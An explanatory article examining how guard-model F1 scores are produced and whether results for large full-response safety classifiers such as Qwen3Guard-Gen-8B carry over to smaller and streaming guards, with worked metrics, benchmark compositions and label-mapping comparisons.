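# Do safety classifier benchmark scores carry over to smaller and streaming models?

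## What is a guard model's score a score of?

A guard model is a language model trained to label a prompt or a response as safe or harmful under a written policy. Companies use guard models to screen what users ask a chat assistant and what it answers. Researchers also use them to filter datasets and to supply safety rewards when training other models. Developers usually compare guard models by their F1 on public benchmarks of labelled prompts and responses. F1 combines how much of the harmful material a guard catches with how often the material it flags is actually harmful. The best-known scores come from models with several billion parameters that read a finished text and write out a verdict. Many deployed guards are smaller, or judge a response while the assistant is still writing it. How far a published score applies to them depends on what the score measured.

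### What a guard model reads and returns

Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that many later guards follow. It is a general language model fine-tuned for one narrow task. Its input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with a description of what the policy allows under each, an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required output format. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that the text violates.

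Prompt classification means judging the user's messages, and response classification means judging the assistant's. Inan and colleagues treated these as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly provide it. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, so the prompt is safe but the response is unsafe. The reverse is just as common. Qwen, Alibaba's language-model team, gives an example for its guard family, Qwen3Guard, in which a user asks how to make a bomb and the assistant declines. The guard labels the prompt unsafe and the response safe.

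A chat system can therefore run a guard on the prompt before it reaches the model, and on the response once the assistant has written some or all of it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that classifiers screened each prompt before it reached Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that the system refused some test prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Qwen3Guard comes in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. A smaller model needs less memory and less computation for each token (a word or fragment of a word), which matters when a company checks every message. Inan and colleagues had already considered cost when they built on the smallest of three Llama 2 models, though its 7 billion parameters made it more than eleven times as large as the smallest Qwen3Guard. Developers now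 promote small guards for their accuracy as well. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presents a classifier with 3 billion parameters as outperforming models up to seven times its size.

Guards also differ in how they deliver a verdict. A generative guard model such as Qwen3Guard-Gen writes a line of text, for instance "Safety: Unsafe", and a short program extracts the label. Other guards have a classification head, a small layer on top of the language model that converts its internal state directly into a score for each label. A single pass can return several scores. For example, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that reads a policy and gives each category a value from 0 to 1, fast enough for live chat. Developers can also get a score from a generative guard by taking the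 probability it assigns to "unsafe" as its first word.

The last difference is timing. In full-response classification, the guard labels the answer once, after it is complete; *NExT-Guard* (2026) calls such guards "post-hoc". But most chat assistants display text as they produce it, so by then the user may have read the harmful part. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives this as the reason for a second design, Qwen3Guard-Stream, which has classification heads and does streaming classification. It labels the response again at every new token, using the prefix, the part written so far.

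### From verdicts to a score

Suppose that a test set holds 100 harmful and 100 safe items, and that a guard flags 90 of the harmful ones and 5 of the safe ones. A confusion matrix sets out the four possible outcomes:

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful items | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) |
| 100 safe items | 5 (false positives) | 95 (true negatives) |

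The common measures, as Google's machine-learning course defines them, are all ratios of these counts. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, here 90 of 100, or 0.90. The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags, 5 of 100, or 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: 90 of 95, about 0.947. Accuracy is the share of all items that the guard labels correctly, 185 of 200, or 0.925. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays near the lower value when the two are far apart:

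F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.947 × 0.90 / (0.947 + 0.90) ≈ 0.923

Papers on guard models usually multiply this by 100 and would print 92.3.

Guards that make very different errors can have the same F1. A guard that caught 96 of the harmful items and raised 12 false alarms would also score 0.923, but it would miss fewer than half as many harmful items as the original guard and wrongly flag more than twice as many safe ones. F1 also depends on the mix of harmful and safe items in the test set. If the original guard kept the same recall and false-positive rate on 100 harmful and 1,000 safe items, it would raise 50 false alarms, and its precision would fall to 0.643 and its F1 to 0.75.

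When a guard returns a number, someone has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. The measures above each describe a guard at one threshold, while AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes its performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. As Google explains, the area equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive item (here, a harmful one) above a randomly chosen negative one. A set of 100 harmful and 100 safe items has 10,000 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.95 means that the harmful item scores higher in about 9,500 of them. Random guessing gives 0.5. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold may exist, but not that the deployed system uses it. A guard that only writes "Safe" or "Unsafe"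 has no adjustable threshold unless its users read the probability the model assigns to that word.

### A score for one model, a deployment of another

Consider a team that reads in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* that Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B averages 90.0 F1 on English prompts. The team wants something cheap and quick to watch its assistant's answers as they appear, so it deploys Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B. Both models belong to one family, follow one safety policy and came out together. Almost everything else differs:

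| | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, as scored | Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, as deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 8 billion parameters | 0.6 billion parameters |
| Task | Prompt classification | Response classification |
| Form of verdict | Written label | Scores from a classification head |
| Training labels | One per prompt or response | One per token of the response |
| Visible text | The complete prompt | The prompt and the response so far |
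| Decision rule | The single label decides | Two consecutive flagged tokens anywhere flag the response |
| Published average F1 (English) | 90.0 on prompts | 79.2 on responses |

The streaming model differs from the generative model in its training labels as well as its output layer. Human annotators rarely agree on the exact token at which a response becomes harmful, so the Qwen team derived token labels automatically from labels for whole responses. The team located the first token at which the text turned unsafe, then gave that token and every later one the label of the whole response.

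The decision rule in the table is a trigger rule, which turns many prefix verdicts into one decision. The generative model has no counterpart to it. A streaming guard can wrongly flag a safe answer at nearly every token, whereas a full-response guard classifies the answer only once. Requiring two flags in a row prevents a single isolated flag from marking the whole response as unsafe.

The published averages of the two models differ by 10.8 points, but more than half of that gap has nothing to do with size or streaming. It arises because the team compared a prompt score with a response task. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B itself averages only 83.9 on English responses, 6.1 points below its prompt average. These averages cover different collections of benchmarks, but the drop also appears where prompts and responses come from the same source. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and model answers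 to them, the 8B generative model scores 100.0 on prompts and 87.2 on responses. On WildGuardTest, it scores 88.9 and 78.9. On Aegis2.0, both scores are 86.1, so the team could not correct for the change of task by subtracting a fixed number of points.

The remaining 4.7 points are the difference between the two models' averages on the same response benchmarks. That gap combines the effects of size, the head, the token labels, the missing text and the trigger rule, and the two averages aren't enough to separate them. The team may also have to convert tokens, which neither average covers. According to Qwen's model card, the streaming guard takes tokens in Qwen3's own vocabulary as input, so if the assistant divides text into tokens differently, the team must convert its output as it is generated.

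A benchmark score, then, belongs to a whole combination: the model's weights, the decoding mode (how the verdict comes about and how much text is available for it), the decision rule, the policy and the test set. Weights get most of the attention because they are what people download, but the other parts can matter more. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context, and since most benchmarks have only two labels, someone must decide which side it falls on. Strict mapping counts it as unsafe and loose mapping as safe. On OpenAIMod, a prompt benchmark with permissive labels, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B scores 68.8 under strict mapping and 81.3 under loose mapping. On Aegis, which has a stricter policy, the order flips to 91.4 and 76.0. The weights are identical in all four cases. (The average of 90.0 takes the better mapping for each benchmark.)

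Inan and colleagues had already run into the underlying problem in 2023, which is that guards are trained on one list of harms and tested on another. Even where the two lists match, the policies may differ on what counts as harmful. A low score can mean that the guard is poor at recognising harm, or that its definition of harm differs from the one the benchmark's annotators used.

Decoding mode also complicates comparisons of streaming guards. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports response F1 and streaming F1 separately. On the public datasets in its comparison, Qwen3Guard-Stream checks every token, while SentGuard checks the accumulated text sentence by sentence and so has far fewer chances to raise an alarm. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) counts a response as unsafe if a simulated token-by-token run sets off its trigger rule, and lists the resulting F1 in the same table as the score of an offline guard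 that has no such rule. Such tables are useful, but differences between the scores reflect the procedures as much as the models.

### Three ways a score can carry over

A benchmark result can "carry over" from a large full-response guard to a small or streaming one in up to three ways. The absolute score carries over if the old configuration scored about 90 and the new one does too. The ranking carries over if the guard that beat its rivals in the old setting still beats them in the new one. The size of a gap carries over if a five-point lead stays at about five points. A team choosing between two products can manage with the ranking alone. If it has to state how much harmful text will get through, it needs absolute figures, and recall matters more than F1. If it is deciding whether a larger model is worth the extra computing cost, it needs the gap.

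Models' absolute scores can fail to carry over to a new test set even when their ranking does. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two standard image recognition benchmarks by closely following the original procedures, then ran existing models on them. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but the order of the models stayed almost exactly the same, and each point of advantage on the old test became more than a point on the new one.

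There is less reason to expect guard models to behave the same way. The image experiment changed only the test set, whereas moving to a small streaming guard also changes the classifier. Rankings of language models are also less stable than rankings of image models were. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems attributes part of this instability to the fact that nobody controls how much test-like material a language model sees in training. A weaker model may outrank a stronger one because it saw more of this material.

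Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how much the rankings of 61 language models varied across 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models identically and −1 when they rank them in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, which means that, ties aside, two benchmarks agreed on the order of about three in every four pairs of models. After they gave every model the same fine-tuning for each benchmark, the average rose to 0.76, or roughly seven pairs in eight. None of the 24 benchmarks tests safety classification, so these figures don't estimate how stable guard rankings are. The same instability is still a concern for guard models, because their developers choose their own training data, and some developers' data will resemble a given benchmark more than others' does.

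Qwen3Guard is a small example of all three outcomes. On English responses, the generative models average 82.0, 83.7 and 83.9 F1 at 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the streaming models average 79.2, 81.8 and 81.1. The streaming scores are all lower, by 1.9 to 2.8 points. The gap between the smallest and largest models is 1.9 points in both designs. The ranking of the top two changes, with the 8B model ahead by 0.2 points in the generative design and the 4B model ahead by 0.7 in streaming, but these margins are too small to settle which is better.

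## How is a guard model's F1 produced, and how far do scoring choices move it?

A guard model's F1 depends on how the model is tested as well as on its weights. Evaluators choose the test items, write the prompt that presents them, reduce the guard's answer to one of two labels and average the results. On English prompts, one of these decisions alone moves Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B's average F1 by almost four points, which is more than its lead over its closest rival. The same decisions affect any comparison with a smaller or streaming guard.

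### From a labelled response to a table entry

Under strict mapping, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B scores 78.9 for responses on WildGuardTest. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) released that test set in *WildGuard*, together with a 7-billion-parameter guard of the same name. They used GPT-4 to write harmful and harmless requests, turned some of them into jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a model's safety training) and collected both compliant answers and refusals from a range of language models. Three people labelled each prompt-response pair, and the team kept the majority label. The team dropped items on which no two annotators agreed, then used GPT-4 to label the rest and checked by hand the items where its label differed from the majority label.

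An evaluator first puts the pair into the guard's own template. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the template for responses has much the same parts as Llama Guard's, plus criteria for recognizing a refusal. The model writes a severity label, a harm category and whether the response refuses the request. A program extracts the severity label and, under strict mapping, changes "controversial" to "unsafe". It then compares the resulting label with the annotators' and calculates F1 with harmful as the positive class, so safe responses that the guard correctly passes don't enter the formula. Finally, the evaluator averages this F1 with the scores from six other benchmarks, weighting all seven equally.

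Evaluators handle each of these steps differently. For all its response results, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) presents the reply as if a user had written it, without the prompt it answers. The paper reports a response F1 of 0.756 in one test harness (the software that runs the evaluation) and 0.671 in another, using the same formula but different test rows. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) counts unreadable answers from the guard model as missed harms when the item is harmful and as false alarms when it is safe.

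Papers use "macro-F1" for different measures. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* uses it for the mean of two F1 scores, one with harmful items as the positive class and one with safe items. On its robustness test, that mean is 0.866, while F1 on the harmful class alone is 0.852. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) uses "macro F1" for an average over benchmarks. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) also describes its scores as macro-averaged, but it reports 99.0 on the HarmBench prompts, which include no safe items. An average over the two classes could not be that high if the guard missed any prompts, so the figure is almost certainly F1 on the harmful class.

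### The usual benchmarks

Rao and colleagues assembled most of the test suite used in recent guard comparisons. They combined five public prompt sets with three public response sets, created a fourth response set by collecting and labelling new responses to XSTest prompts, and added WildGuardTest. The Qwen team followed their settings for English and added Aegis 2.0 for both prompt and response classification. It also built its own response set, Think, by running reasoning models on BeaverTails prompts and having people label the reasoning and answers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses the same seven prompt sets as Qwen, and Zaratiana and colleagues use five of them.

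The table gives the composition of the public sets. The counts for Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardTest come from Ovalle and colleagues, and the rest from Rao and colleagues. The last column shows the F1 of a hypothetical guard that catches 90% of harmful items and flags 5% of safe ones on every set.

| Benchmark | Task | Items | Harmful | Harmful share | F1 of the imaginary guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
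| ToxicChat | Prompts | 2,853 | 362 | 12.7% | 0.80 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Prompts | 1,680 | 522 | 31.1% | 0.90 |
| Aegis | Prompts | 359 | 233 | 64.9% | 0.93 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Prompts | 1,964 | 1,059 | 53.9% | 0.93 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Prompts | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0.95 |
| HarmBench | Prompts | 239 | 239 | 100% | 0.95 |
| WildGuardTest | Prompts | 1,699 | 754 | 44.4% | 0.92 |
| HarmBench | Responses | 602 | 273 | 45.3% | 0.92 |
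| SafeRLHF | Responses | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 0.92 |
| BeaverTails | Responses | 3,021 | 1,733 | 57.4% | 0.93 |
| XSTest | Responses | 446 | 78 | 17.5% | 0.84 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Responses | 813 | 394 | 48.5% | 0.92 |
| WildGuardTest | Responses | 1,709 | 284 | 16.6% | 0.84 |

Sources disagree on the counts for the WildGuardTest and XSTest rows. The *WildGuard* paper lists 1,756 prompts and 1,766 responses for WildGuardTest, slightly more than the released files contain. Its main text also swaps the XSTest counts, giving 368 harmful responses and 78 benign ones. The paper's appendix and Ovalle and colleagues both give 78 harmful and 368 benign.

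The sets contain very different material. ToxicChat consists of real requests to a public chatbot demo, most of them harmless. SimpleSafetyTests is a list of 100 handwritten prompts on subjects such as suicide, child abuse and fraud. The HarmBench prompts were written to test whether chat models resist attacks, not to test classifiers, but Rao and colleagues reused them as prompts that a guard should flag. XSTest pairs harmless questions that sound dangerous with answers from several models.

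The response sets also overlap. SafeRLHF shares its prompts with BeaverTails, and Qwen took the prompts for Think from the BeaverTails test set. Three of the seven scores in Qwen's response average therefore depend on one source of prompts, and a guard that happens to suit those prompts will score higher on all three.

Rao and colleagues tested on samples of BeaverTails and SafeRLHF to save computation: 3,021 of about 33,400 BeaverTails items, and 1,000 SafeRLHF prompts with one safe and one unsafe response each. Later papers often copy scores from earlier tables. Qwen's figures for WildGuard-7B match the original paper's to the decimal on the shared sets, and the figures for rival guards in *GLiGuard* match Qwen's. Zaratiana and colleagues report 84.5 on SafeRLHF for their own 0.3-billion-parameter model, 14 points above the best copied score. The model may be that good at the task, but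 when a team runs only its own model and copies the other scores, readers can't be sure that every guard was tested on the same 2,000 prompt-response pairs.

### Why the harmful share matters

The imaginary guard behaves identically on all thirteen sets, yet its F1 runs from 0.80 to 0.95. Rewriting F1 in terms of recall and the false-positive rate shows why. Let R be recall, f the false-positive rate, h the share of harmful items and N the number of items. The guard then produces

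- true positives: R × h × N
- false negatives: (1 − R) × h × N
- false positives: f × (1 − h) × N

F1 equals twice the true positives, divided by twice the true positives plus the false positives plus the false negatives. Putting in the three expressions and dividing everything by h × N leaves

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + f × (1 − h)/h)

The fraction (1 − h)/h is the number of safe items for each harmful one. It multiplies the false-positive rate, so false alarms cost more F1 where harmful items are rare. The responses in WildGuardTest include 1,425 safe items and 284 harmful ones, or 5.02 safe items per harmful one. With 90% recall and 5% false positives,

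F1 = 1.8 / (1.9 + 0.05 × 5.02) ≈ 0.84

BeaverTails has 1,288 safe responses and 1,733 harmful ones, or 0.74 safe responses per harmful one. On this dataset, the same guard's F1 is 1.8 / (1.9 + 0.05 × 0.74) ≈ 0.93. The nine-point difference between the two scores comes entirely from the datasets.

The mix also affects how much F1 moves when the guard changes. If the guard's false-positive rate doubled to 10%, its F1 would drop from 0.84 to 0.75 on WildGuardTest but only from 0.93 to 0.91 on BeaverTails. The BeaverTails score alone would barely reflect that the guard now interrupted twice as many harmless answers. If one message in a hundred were harmful, the original guard's F1 would be 0.26, because about 85% of the messages it flagged would be safe.

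Ovalle and colleagues isolated the effect of class balance on F1. They took a filtered version of OpenAI Moderation with 390 harmful and 1,128 safe prompts, then repeated harmful prompts at random until the two groups were equal in size. This repetition barely changes recall or the false-positive rate. On the original mix, Mistral's Shieldstral had an F1 of 0.733 and the Iris guard 0.873. On the balanced mix they scored 0.886 and 0.936, so Iris's lead shrank from 14 points to 5. Solving the F1 formula for both mixes gives Shieldstral a recall of about 99% and a false-positive rate of about 25%, against roughly 95% and 8% for Iris. These rates describe the guards far better than any of the four F1 scores, and a team could use them to work out the F1 for its own traffic.

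On a set with no safe items, (1 − h)/h is zero and the formula reduces to

F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

On SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, the false-positive rate doesn't affect F1. The score depends only on recall and is higher than the recall itself. The original Llama Guard's 67.2 on the HarmBench prompts, for example, means it caught about half of them. SimpleSafetyTests is small enough that scores can be converted back into counts. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B's 99.5 under strict mapping means it missed one prompt in 100, and its 97.4 under loose mapping means it missed five.

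A guard that flagged every prompt would score 100 on both sets, which make up two sevenths of the English prompt average. Based on the counts in the table, it would average 68.6 over all seven sets. ShieldGemma-27B, a 27-billion-parameter guard from Google, averages 70.0 in Qwen's table. ShieldGemma's errors are quite different, since it misses many HarmBench prompts and does well on OpenAI Moderation. Because the average puts these two guards within two points of each other, it is a poor guide to which guard a company could actually use.

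Equal weighting also distorts the average, because the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests count for as much as the 2,853 of ToxicChat. One more missed prompt in SimpleSafetyTests lowers the seven-set average by about 0.07 points, while one ToxicChat error barely changes it. *RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each benchmark by its number of items, which removes the problem of tiny sets but gives most of the influence to ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. These two prompt sets have the most permissive labels, which matters a great deal for a guard with three labels.

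### What "controversial" means

Qwen reserves the "controversial" label for content whose harmfulness depends on context. Few training examples had this label at first, so the team assigned most of the labels by machine. It split its training data in half and trained models on each half with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that some leaned towards "unsafe" and others towards "safe". Each half was then labelled by the models trained on the other half, and the team labelled an item "controversial" if the two kinds of model disagreed. (The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contradicts itself on which proportion produces which tendency.) Finally, the team used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to correct noisy labels.

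The label marks borderline items, which strict mapping counts as unsafe and loose mapping counts as safe. The choice can change the results substantially. On the requests in Ovalle and colleagues' own test set, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B flags 29.3% of the safe items under strict mapping and 5.9% under loose mapping. Its F1 scores of 78.4 and 64.0 imply that it catches about 86% of the harmful requests under strict mapping and about 50% under loose mapping.

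The Qwen team argues for two mappings because the benchmarks follow different policies, so no single cut-off can suit them all. It plotted precision against recall for several guards and found that WildGuard-7B fits the labels in Aegis but is far too restrictive for those in OpenAI Moderation. The benchmarks disagree more about prompts than about responses. The team suggests that some benchmark developers let borderline prompts through and trust the assistant to answer them safely, while others want those prompts blocked. A guard with only two labels must be trained to either allow or block borderline cases, and it will lose points on every benchmark that follows the opposite policy.

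To test the third label, the team trained a 4-billion-parameter version without it. On most sets, the better of the two mappings beat this two-label version. The gains were largest on ToxicChat (80.9 against 71.1) and OpenAI Moderation (80.2 against 70.2). The averages over all seven prompt sets, which the report doesn't print, allow a more exact reading:

| 4B model in the ablation | Seven prompt sets | Seven response sets |
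|---|---|---|
| Two labels only | 85.8 | 82.2 |
| Three labels, strict throughout | 85.6 | 83.1 |
| Three labels, loose throughout | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Three labels, better mapping for each set | 89.4 | 83.4 |

For prompts, the third label brings no improvement when the mapping is fixed. The whole gain of 3.6 points comes from being able to switch mappings. For responses, strict mapping beats the two-label model by about a point, mostly because of a rise from 77.1 to 82.5 on Think. The ablation therefore supports the claim that the label makes the guard adjustable, but gives little reason to think it makes the guard better at telling harmful prompts from safe ones.

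*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) similarly finds that Qwen3Guard has the best average AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) of the guards it compares, but a lower F1 than the paper's own guard on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. Like AUROC, AUPRC summarizes performance over all thresholds. Qwen3Guard ranks the prompts well, but its threshold is wrong for those two datasets.

### One model, three averages

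Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B's best-mapping average on English prompts is 90.0, and we can calculate its average under a fixed mapping from the individual scores. PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, the strongest rival in Qwen's table, has only two labels and so only one set of scores.

| English prompts | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, loose | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
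| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B averages slightly below PolyGuard when either mapping is applied to every test set, but 3.0 points above it when the better mapping is chosen for each set. Its averages under the two mappings are nearly equal only because large differences cancel out. Loose mapping gains more than 26 points in total on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation and loses almost as many on the other five sets.

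Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B's response average hardly depends on whether the mapping is strict or loose. It is 83.6 with strict mapping throughout and 82.4 with loose, while the published best-mapping figure is 83.9. All three are above the 79.9 of its closest rival, WildGuard-7B. The response scores in Qwen's report are therefore a much safer basis for comparison than the better-known prompt scores, which matters for streaming guards because their main job is to judge responses.

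Weighting the benchmarks by size breaks the near-tie on prompts. Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 76.46 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B under strict mapping and 83.72 under loose mapping. With the loose score, it practically ties with the 4B version and beats every other guard in their table on prompts. With the strict score, it falls below the older WildGuard, which scores 77.81. Zaratiana and colleagues use only strict scores and leave out ToxicChat and the first Aegis set. In their table, PolyGuard leads with 89.4, ahead of Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B with 88.7. If they had used the better mapping for each of their five sets, as Qwen does, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B would have scored 91.2 and ranked first.

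The best-mapping average uses the test labels to decide how to score the model, a choice that a guard with two labels doesn't get. Overfitting to random quirks of the sample can't explain much of the result, because the mappings differ by 12 to 15 points on the three sets that matter most, and a small separate sample would almost certainly have led to the same choices. The 90.0 average is a reasonable estimate for a team that knows how strict its own policy is and sets the mapping to match. It is misleading as a ranking against guards with a fixed cut-off, because it compares a model tuned to each benchmark with untuned models.

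The same freedom would have raised the score of an older guard, Aegis-Guard. Rao and colleagues tested two versions of it, one that treats items marked "Needs Caution" as harmful and one that treats them as benign. The paper lists them as separate models, and each has an average F1 of 80.0 on the five public prompt sets. Taking the better version for each set would have produced an average of 82.0.

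In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana and colleagues tried four rules for combining their model's outputs, such as flagging a prompt when either the safety label or the harm category indicates a problem. The safety label alone averages 87.0 over five prompt sets. They adopted the rule with the highest average on those same sets, 87.7, a gain of 0.7 points. Choosing the best rule separately for each set would have raised the average to 88.8, a gain of 1.8 points over the safety label alone.

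Teams can measure this effect by holding out some data. The streaming guard of Lenin and colleagues averages 83.6 on six response benchmarks with the decision rule they chose, and 83.3 on halves of the data that they did not use to choose it. The difference is small because one rule had to serve all six benchmarks. Baselines can also benefit from selection. Rao and colleagues tried several prompts for GPT-4 and kept the one that did best across their evaluations overall.

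Later papers have not settled on one convention. *Exstill* (2026) follows Qwen and scores every guard by the better of the two readings for each benchmark. This doesn't help Llama Guard 4, which only answers safe or unsafe. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports the strict and loose results separately. In one of its multilingual comparisons, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B averages 87.1 under loose mapping, above ShieldGemma-9B (86.0), but 78.9 under strict mapping, below WildGuard-7B (80.1). On the English prompts of RTP-LX, a multilingual prompt set in Qwen's own evaluation, the same model scores higher under strict mapping (92.1) than under loose (74.8).

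The choice also changes how large a new model's improvement looks. The smaller model in *HaloGuard 1.0*, with 0.8 billion parameters, averages 90.9 on the same seven prompt sets. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B's published average is 0.9 points lower, and the better of its two fixed-mapping averages is 4.6 points lower.

One entry in Qwen's tables is probably wrong. The main results list a score of 85.6 for the 4B generative model on the WildGuardTest prompts under strict mapping, but a later table on the effect of cleaning the training labels lists 88.4. All the model's other scores match between the two tables. The later table also reports an average improvement of 0.47 points on prompts, which is consistent only with 88.4. If 88.4 is correct, the model's published prompt average should be 89.7 instead of 89.3, and the 8B model leads it by 0.3 points instead of 0.7.

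### Changing the labels instead of the mapping

A mapping adapts the guard's answers to the benchmark, but some researchers have instead questioned the benchmark's labels, with good reason. On WildGuardTest, the three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Majority voting gives each item a single label, but it doesn't make borderline cases clearer.

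In two audits, reviewers judged many benchmark labels to be wrong. *CourtGuard* (2026) re-examined items that its system flagged as harmful but the benchmark labeled safe. It changed a label only if three human auditors all agreed with the system, and it reports that 14.67% of labels flipped on BeaverTails and 14.44% on ToxicChat. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports an error in the opposite direction. After a review of its guard's remaining failures, it concludes that most of the apparent misses were harmless prompts labeled harmful. Both audits started from disagreements between a benchmark and the paper's own system, so each was likely to find the kind of mistake that made its system look better.

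Ovalle and colleagues filtered whole benchmarks to keep only items whose labels fit the policy that their model, Iris, had learned in training. Iris has classification heads for 14 harm categories. They gave the policy to two general-purpose language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and removed an item when both disagreed with its original label. This removed 891 of 5,582 requests (16.0%) and 1,242 of 7,650 responses (16.2%). Nearly nine in ten of the removed items had been labelled harmful. On BeaverTails, they removed 613 responses labelled harmful and only 62 labelled safe, whereas the *CourtGuard* audit had found harmful items among those labelled safe in the same benchmark.

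The filter reversed the order of Iris and Shieldstral on both tasks:

| Mean F1 | Iris | Shieldstral |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, all items | 0.816 | 0.819 |
| Requests, after filtering | 0.941 | 0.874 |
| Responses, all items | 0.820 | 0.853 |
| Responses, after filtering | 0.933 | 0.904 |

Neither guard's verdicts changed, but on requests Iris went from a virtual tie with Shieldstral to a 6.7-point lead. On responses, Shieldstral went from 3.3 points ahead of Iris to 2.9 points behind.

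On the HarmBench prompts, for example, the filter removed 100 of the 239, and Iris's F1 rose from 0.774 to 0.996. The set has no safe prompts, so the number of misses can be calculated from F1. Iris missed 88 prompts before filtering and one afterwards, which means the filter removed 87 of the misses. Many of those may have concerned copyright, because Rao and colleagues included HarmBench's copyright requests in the set and the Iris policy has no category for copyright. A guard that ignores such requests is working as its developers intended, so counting them as failures is a poor way to measure how well it recognizes harm. But the 0.774 is more useful to a company that wants to block requests for copyrighted text.

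The two judge models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, were also among the models compared, and the filter deleted exactly those items on which both had disagreed with the benchmark's label. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and report both filtered and unfiltered results. Filtering raised the judges' scores on requests by 17.0 and 16.3 points. Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model that played no part in the filtering, gained 16.8, so the judges don't seem to have benefited much more than similar models given the same policy. Shieldstral was also given the policy but gained only 5.5 points, which suggests that its verdicts had followed the benchmarks' original labels more closely than the policy in its prompt.

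## Do a large guard model's results hold for a smaller one?

A large guard model's results on English responses mostly hold for a smaller one. A small guard trained on the same data as a larger model in its family often scores only about two F1 points lower. But in one family the gap is more than 15 points, and even when the average scores are close, the small model can be much weaker in some languages, on borderline material or on unfamiliar text. In every comparison below, the guard receives the complete text before classifying it.

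### Qwen3Guard at three sizes

The three Qwen3Guard-Gen models follow one policy and learned from one collection of 1.19 million labelled examples. They differ mainly in the base model, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of size. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these F1 scores, each using the better mapping:

| Test | 0.6B | 4B | 8B | Gap, 0.6B to 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
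| English responses | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 | 1.9 |
| Chinese responses | 84.9 | 87.3 | 87.1 | 2.2 |
| Multilingual responses (PolyGuard-Response) | 74.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 3.4 |
| Multilingual prompts (RTP-LX) | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 | 10.2 |
| RTP-LX, English only | 90.2 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 1.9 |
| RTP-LX, Japanese only | 87.1 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 4.2 |
| RTP-LX, Korean only | 77.1 | 85.7 | 86.2 | 9.1 |
| RTP-LX, Arabic only | 75.7 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 12.7 |
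| RTP-LX, average of 30 other languages | 72.2 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 11.7 |

The gaps between model sizes on English responses are small and hardly depend on the choice of mapping. With strict mapping throughout, the 4B and 8B models both average 83.6 and the 0.6B model averages 81.6. Whichever mapping it uses, the 0.6B model also beats WildGuard-7B, which averages 79.9 on the same seven sets.

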